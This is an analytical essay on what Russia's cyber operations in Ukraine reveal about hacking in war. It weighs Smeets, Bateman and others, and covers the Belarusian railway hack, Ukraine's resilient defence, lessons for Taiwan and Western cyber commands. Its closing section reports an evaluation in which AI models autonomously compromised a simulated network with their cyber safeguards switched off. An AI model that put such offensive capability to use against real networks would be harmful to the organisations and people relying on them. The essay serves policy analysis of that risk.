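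Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Kostyuk and Gartzke accept that stolen information can help Russia choose targets, but they do not count this as evidence that cyber and conventional operations work together, because it does not make a shell more powerful. Smeets would call the hacking an enabling operation because it still helps the attack. His definition seems more useful, because armies value knowing where to aim.

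Bateman compares Russia's cyber effect operations, which he calls "fires", with its kinetic attacks. He examines individual hacks and the whole campaign, and judges them by their effects because the hackers' intentions are often unclear. He finds that kinetic attacks seem to have done "multiple orders of magnitude more damage" (at least a hundred times as much) to almost every type of target that both kinds of attack hit. Cyber effect operations may have added modestly to the chaos of the invasion before they declined steeply. *One Year of Hostilities in Ukraine*, by the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), describes a similar pattern, with a very intense first month, mostly of wiper attacks, followed by less intense operations.

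Bateman thinks many things held Russia back. After only a few weeks, it apparently could no longer sustain the tempo a war of this size required, and it stretched its hackers further by continuing to target the rest of the world. Its leaders were also unwilling or unable to fight the kind of precise, intelligence-guided war in which hacking is most useful. Ukraine defended itself exceptionally well, with help from foreign governments and technology companies. Bateman writes that Russia's hackers might not have been much more useful to its army even if several of these factors had been different.

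The shortage of capacity is close to Smeets's own explanation, but that explanation leaves out the other causes, because PETIO describes the attacker's cyber force and not the army it serves or the defender it faces. Jeremy Fleming, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, also credited the defenders. Chatham House quotes him as saying there had been "plenty of cyber" in the war but that Ukraine had defended itself very effectively. Smeets could answer that a good defender makes every step of an attack more likely to fail, so defence is part of the difficulty he describes. That is reasonable, but it also makes Russia's failures weaker evidence about the quality of its hackers.

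Bateman's long list of causes is hard to test, since almost any outcome would fit some combination of them. He also assumes that undetected operations exist but are not vastly more effective than the known ones. Most of his information comes from interested parties such as Ukraine's government, which wants to keep up morale and foreign support, and technology companies, which want to advertise their help. Outsiders can also miss important operations, as they did with Sandworm's power cut of October 2022, which became public only 11 months after Bateman's paper. That one outage would not overturn his comparison of cyber operations with missiles and artillery, though many hidden ones might weaken it.

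He is also sceptical about the value of Russian cyber espionage. He found that Russian artillery seemed to rely on drones and other sources to find its targets, with little sign of help from hackers. Smeets suggests that Russia is now concentrating more on enabling operations, but he is describing a later stage of the war, so the two views do not necessarily conflict. *Offensive Cyber Operations and Combat Effectiveness After Ukraine* (Soesanto and Gajos, 2025) includes Ukrainian government figures that fit such a change. Critical and high-severity incidents fell from 997 in 2022 to 367 in 2023, and there were 48 high-severity incidents in the first half of 2024. Total incidents rose from 1,079 in the first half of 2023 to 1,729 in the first half of 2024.

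Ukraine's cybersecurity agency said that by 2024 Russian hackers were concentrating on anything directly connected to the fighting. The agency's figures are evidence of what the hackers were trying to do, but not of whether the hacking helped Russian troops. The figures also come from Ukraine, and outsiders cannot check how officials decided which incidents were severe.

### Does the explanation apply beyond this war?

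Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty make the most general claim, saying with "high certainty" that the limits on cyber operations will persist because they result from the way hacking works. Kostyuk and Gartzke also expect "more of the same", but they accept that other countries may behave differently and that armies may get better at combining hacking with other operations. Bateman is more cautious still, treating Russia as one case that other countries should compare with their own circumstances.

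The Carnegie Endowment's *Integrating Cyber Into Warfighting* warns that some of the factors that may have weakened Russia's operations might not apply elsewhere. CSIS likewise says that its data cannot show whether the operations' limited effect was due to the nature of cyberspace or the strength of Ukraine's defences. Kerr argues that some analysts may have overestimated Russia by assuming that its skill at covert hacking in peacetime would carry over into open war. She adds that it would be just as wrong to conclude from Russia's poor wartime results that it is weak at covert operations.

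Smeets's argument falls between these positions. He expects every state to find precise attacks difficult, but some to be much better at them than others. Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty could object that Russia was one of the most experienced cyber powers and had practised on Ukraine for eight years, so if it could do so little, other states should not expect much more. Smeets could reply that an experienced state can still be unready for a particular war, and participants in the 2023 workshop doubted that Russia was ready for this one. Evidence from one country cannot settle this, because either Russia's poor planning or the general difficulty of hacking would have produced much the same results.

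Stefan Soesanto and Wiktoria Gajos challenge the emphasis on precision. They argue that in a long war the number of operations matters more than the quality of each one. Defenders learn to protect their most important systems better over time, so an attacker must bring in more people or choose weaker targets to keep up its tempo. Russia also has to keep hacking other parts of the world, which limits what it can do in Ukraine. Ukraine can direct all its efforts at Russia, and it has recruited volunteers and hacktivists to attack targets such as banks, pharmacies and theatres. It did this without first setting up a military cyber command.

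This is a real challenge to Smeets's *No Shortcuts*, because if enough small attacks can wear down an enemy, no single attack has to work on time. Smeets could answer that the Ukrainian campaign consists largely of attacks he considers easy, and that disrupting a Russian bank does not help a brigade that needs support at a particular hour. The evidence of greater effects is also thin. In July 2025, for example, Ukrainian military intelligence and allied hackers attacked the Russian drone supplier Gaskar, but the claim that they disabled its production line comes from the hackers' own Telegram channel.

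In a review for American University, Jake Sepich questions another of the book's claims, that states can rarely borrow cyber weapons from their allies. Smeets argues that sharing makes sense only if nobody can turn the weapon against the state that provided it. Sepich thinks Smeets understates how often this condition holds, because allies could share ways into software that only their adversaries use. His example, NotPetya, fits this argument poorly because the malware spread beyond Ukraine.

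## What should states expect of cyber operations in another major war?

In another major war, states should probably expect hacking to help their other forces more often than it replaces them. Smeets sees Russia moving in this direction in Ukraine. Similarly, SWP finds that cyber operations still appear to be most valuable for intelligence and reconnaissance. Ariel Levite of the Carnegie Endowment argues that hacking takes on a supporting role once open fighting starts, though it can still distract an enemy or throw it off balance for a while.

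### Cameras, Delta and an artillery app

Smeets told Hear This Idea that footage from the hacked border cameras could help Russian drone crews find targets. Delta, the Ukrainian military's battlefield information system, is a more valuable target because a hacker who could read it might learn where Ukrainian troops are and what they know about the Russians. Grossman and colleagues cite a December 2022 alert in which Ukraine's computer emergency team warned of malware aimed at Delta's users. The alert is evidence that hackers tried to get into Delta, but not that Russian troops ever used information from it.

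Smeets also gives an example from before the full-scale invasion, when, by his account, a Russian hacking unit gained access to an Android app that the Ukrainian military had developed to help artillery crews set the range of their guns. He says that Russia could have used this access to locate the guns and attack them. He does not name any gun that Russia found this way, so the example illustrates how an enabling operation could work but is weak evidence that this one did.

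Outsiders will struggle to measure how much such hacking helps. A drone crew may be able to locate the same truck from a hacked camera, its own footage and an informer's tip. An army could compare how quickly its crews find targets with and without hacked information, but it would have good reason to keep the results secret.

Participants in the 2023 workshop also warned against treating cyberattacks as a sign that a physical attack is coming. If defenders expect an assault wherever they see cyberattacks, an attacker can mislead them by hacking targets away from the planned assault. The participants compared this to 1944, when the Allies planted false clues that left Normandy lightly defended before the landings there.

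### The Belarusian railway

One of the best-known attempts to hinder the Russian army by hacking came from the Cyber Partisans, a small Belarusian group that does not appear to work for any government. It formed in September 2020, after President Alexander Lukashenko claimed victory in a disputed election and cracked down on protesters. In May 2022, Smeets and Brita Achberger of ECCRI wrote in Good Authority that the group's members were former IT professionals, who said their number had recently doubled from 15 to 30. Only a handful of them reportedly did the hacking. Smeets and Achberger credit much of the group's success in choosing targets to a partnership with ByPOL, an organisation of former Belarusian officials.

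The group hacked the Belarusian railway because Russia was using it to move troops and equipment. The hackers encrypted important files on the railway's computers, which caused delays. According to *Belarus's New Revolutionaries* (2023), they offered to unlock the computers if Russian troops left Belarus and the government freed certain political prisoners. They also claimed to have switched the traffic control systems in Minsk and Orsha to manual operation, to slow the trains down without causing emergencies. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that they chose not to disable the signalling and emergency controls. They said they might disable them in future if they were confident that no innocent people would get hurt.

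Grossman and colleagues write that the hack prevented Russian artillery and troops from moving into Ukraine. Smeets and Achberger write more cautiously that it "reportedly halted" these movements and that nobody could yet determine the full impact. In the podcast, Smeets says only that the group disrupted some of Russia's military supplies. The cautious versions seem closer to the evidence, because many of the group's claims are impossible to verify. Smeets and Achberger also do not say how many trains stopped or for how long.

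States should still expect groups like the Cyber Partisans to join future wars. Smeets calls that group perhaps the first real "digital resistance movement", because it is centralised and has an explicit goal, overthrowing Lukashenko. He also asks whether a member living in, say, the Netherlands or London should be allowed to attack another country's critical infrastructure.

The 2023 participants had similar worries about the IT Army of Ukraine, which gives volunteers around the world step-by-step instructions for attacking Russian targets. Civilians who join the fighting can lose their legal protection, and untrained hackers are more likely to cause damage beyond their target. Participants also asked what these volunteers would do with their new skills after the war.

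### Defence and outside help

Participants in the 2023 workshop thought that Ukraine's experience had weakened the common assumption that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. The reasoning behind that assumption is that a defender has to protect everything, while an attacker needs to get in only once. Ukraine had withstood constant attacks by building resilient systems, which keep working or recover quickly when part of them fails. It had been learning to do this since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and it knew Russian methods well.

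Levite adds that Russia's hacking before the invasion helped the defenders by alerting Ukraine and its allies to the threat and revealing some of Russia's intended targets.

Foreign companies provided much of the defence. In the hours before the invasion, officials worked directly with industry to warn all 30 NATO members about a new wiper. In November 2022 Britain announced a £6.35 million package of cyber aid. The same month, Microsoft said it had committed more than $400 million to supporting Ukraine since February.

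Participants warned other countries not to count on companies being as generous as they were in Ukraine. Companies answer to their shareholders, and in another war their interests may differ from those of governments. Participants generally thought governments should set out what they expect of companies in wartime, and some said governments should be ready to pay for it. Others wondered whether people had overstated the companies' achievements in Ukraine, since it was unclear which kinds of help had made a real difference.

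It is also hard to separate the effect of Ukraine's strong defences from that of Russia's poor preparation, and Ukraine's resilience did not prevent the Kyivstar attack later in 2023.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency that promotes resilience, helped fund the workshop and its report. Computer Weekly's *CyberUK 23* (2023) reports that Paul Chichester, the agency's operations director, praised the report's insights into "the power of resilient systems". SWP also describes Ukraine as a resilient defender, so the agency's interest in the subject is no reason to dismiss the finding. But one country's success does not show that defenders generally have the advantage.

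### Why Ukraine is a poor guide to Taiwan

The war has led many observers to ask how Taiwan would cope with an attack by China. The 2023 participants overwhelmingly agreed that comparisons between the two cases miss important differences. Ukraine is large and shares land borders with several allies, so help can arrive overland, whereas Taiwan is an island. This could also affect cyber defence, because repairs often require equipment. Viasat had to ship replacement modems after the attack on its network, and Taiwan could not rely on such deliveries under a blockade.

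China is also a very different adversary from Russia. Participants thought Russia and other countries were unlikely to repeat Russia's poor preparation for the invasion.

Better preparation would probably matter most at the start of a war. Levite argues that hackers have a strong incentive to attack before the fighting begins, because events on the battlefield can ruin an attack they have spent months preparing. A well-prepared attacker might therefore open with several operations on the scale of the Viasat attack.

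However, secrecy makes this harder. Levite thinks President Vladimir Putin's extreme secrecy about whether and when he would invade hurt Russia's performance in every area. Any government planning a surprise attack would have to choose between telling its hackers early and reducing the risk of a leak.

Levite argues that Russia's results in Ukraine may not apply elsewhere because Russia has its own approach to cyber warfare, Ukraine had help from leading cyber powers and companies, and Ukrainian defenders were skilled and experienced. He also argues that attackers find it very difficult to keep outsiders from intervening in the digital part of a war. If so, Taiwan might still receive help with its networks even if ships could not reach it.

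The report of the first ECCRI workshop raised a different objection to using Ukraine as a test case. According to The Record, it pointed out that all major cyberattacks on Ukraine since 2014 had taken place during a war, so hacking was always secondary to conventional weapons. Russia might use cyberattacks quite differently against a country it was not already fighting.

Taiwan cannot tell from these differences whether to expect more or less damage than Ukraine suffered. China might prepare better than Russia did, but if Smeets is right, it would also find precise attacks difficult.

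### Cyber commands without practice

Russia's difficulties do not show that NATO's cyber forces would do better. The Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025) likewise advises governments to distinguish Russia's capabilities from how well it used them in the war.

Smeets thinks many Western cyber forces have too little chance to practise. Many countries have set up cyber commands since about 2010 and given them rules like those for other military units. In Germany and the Netherlands, for example, a command needs a mandate from parliament to carry out effect operations. Some commands cannot operate in peacetime at all, even to spy. Smeets asks how such a command can recruit, train and keep the people it would need in a war.

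Smeets says that the Dutch cyber command has never deployed independently and may struggle to attract talent, although the country's intelligence services are well respected. Germany's command looks large, but many of its staff essentially work in IT. Some countries have thought six weeks of training was enough to prepare a military hacker, while others have concluded that it takes at least a year.

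Smeets regards close cooperation between military and intelligence hackers as a good sign. His example is Britain's National Cyber Force, whose staff may be able to improve their skills on real missions every day. He gives much less weight to international exercises, rankings of cyber power, and a government's promise to use its cyber forces on NATO's behalf.

Western forces usually also have a harder task than Russia's, because they more often need precise effects and must make a strong case beforehand that the operation will not harm anyone but its target.

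The United States has far more experience with cyber operations than most of its allies, but the evidence about its wartime performance is mixed. After Stuxnet, it drew up a plan called Nitro Zeus to attack Iran's critical infrastructure if negotiations failed, but never carried it out. It used cyber operations against the Islamic State, and some generals considered them highly effective. Ash Carter, then US defence secretary, thought the military had offered him few options and that these often achieved little. Smeets suggests that these judgements may depend on people's jobs, since a general in charge of cyber operations has more reason to praise them.

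Some European officials want to build more offensive cyber capacity. At the Munich Security Conference, Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, said it was not enough for Europe to defend itself. Tom Uren replies in *Europe's cyber bullets can't replace political will* that Europe could already have struck back with the options it has. If Smeets is right, political will would not be enough either, because a government that authorises its first attack during a crisis may be relying on hackers who have never carried one out.

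### A shrinking public record

States that want to learn from the war have less and less public evidence. Smeets says that in the war's first months, technology companies and Ukraine's government had a kind of bargain. Ukraine let the companies talk about the attacks they had helped to stop, which brought Ukraine attention and gave the companies good publicity. Both have since said much less in public.

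The record was incomplete even in 2023. Participants said Ukraine chose carefully what its Western partners could see and revealed little about its own military hacking. Many attacks on Ukraine also went unreported. Companies that left the Russian market lost sources of data there, and the specialists who track hackers do not always have the time or training to follow the ground war too.

Even less is known about Western operations. Western security companies have the clearest view of their customers' networks, which are mostly in the West, but Western governments mostly hack targets elsewhere. A company that did discover a Western operation might not want to expose it, especially if the government responsible was a customer.

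These gaps probably distort public understanding of the war. Victims discover a wiper when their computers stop working, but a hacked camera is useful only until its owner notices the hack. If Russia has moved from wipers to enabling operations, as Smeets suggests, its hacking has become harder to see just as Ukraine and the companies have become less willing to describe it.

Access to secrets would not necessarily settle the argument. Smeets has never held a security clearance, and he says former officials sometimes tell him after a talk that his conclusions would change if he knew what they had planned. But people with access to the secrets also disagree about how well cyber operations work, as the dispute over the Islamic State campaign shows.

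### What AI could change

In the 2025 podcast interview, Smeets was cautious about how AI would affect cyber operations. He said both attackers and defenders would use it at every stage, from studying a target to stealing or destroying its data. He was unsure how much it would help people find new software flaws.

Smeets was most worried about criminals. Ransomware gangs used to steal more data than they could read, often in languages they did not know. With AI, they can quickly find out what they have, which gives them more power over their victims. He admitted that there was no hard evidence of this yet. An army could also use AI to search stolen messages or camera footage for targets, which might make enabling operations more useful.

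Smeets also said that if AI could do the work of a mid-level software engineer, it could write malware for a cyber command. With the right data and somewhere to test the results, a state could then work at a scale that was impossible at the time of the interview. In terms of his PETIO framework, AI could ease the shortage of skilled people and speed up tool development. The cyber command would still need realistic test networks and an organisation that could fit an attack into a military plan.

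In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Michael Sulmeyer (2026) gives a similar account of what has limited cyber operations. Attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, work around complex secrecy rules, and assemble enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

AI has since made rapid progress on the parts of an attack that used to require experts. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports a test on the institute's hardest simulated network. The two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, although the testers had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. An AI model had first completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network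 only in April. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, so a force with access to such a model could attempt many more break-ins than its human hackers could.

The test was easier than a wartime operation because the network had no active defenders, AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. In a war, the defenders would have AI too. AISI did not test whether the models could produce a particular effect at a set time to support troops.
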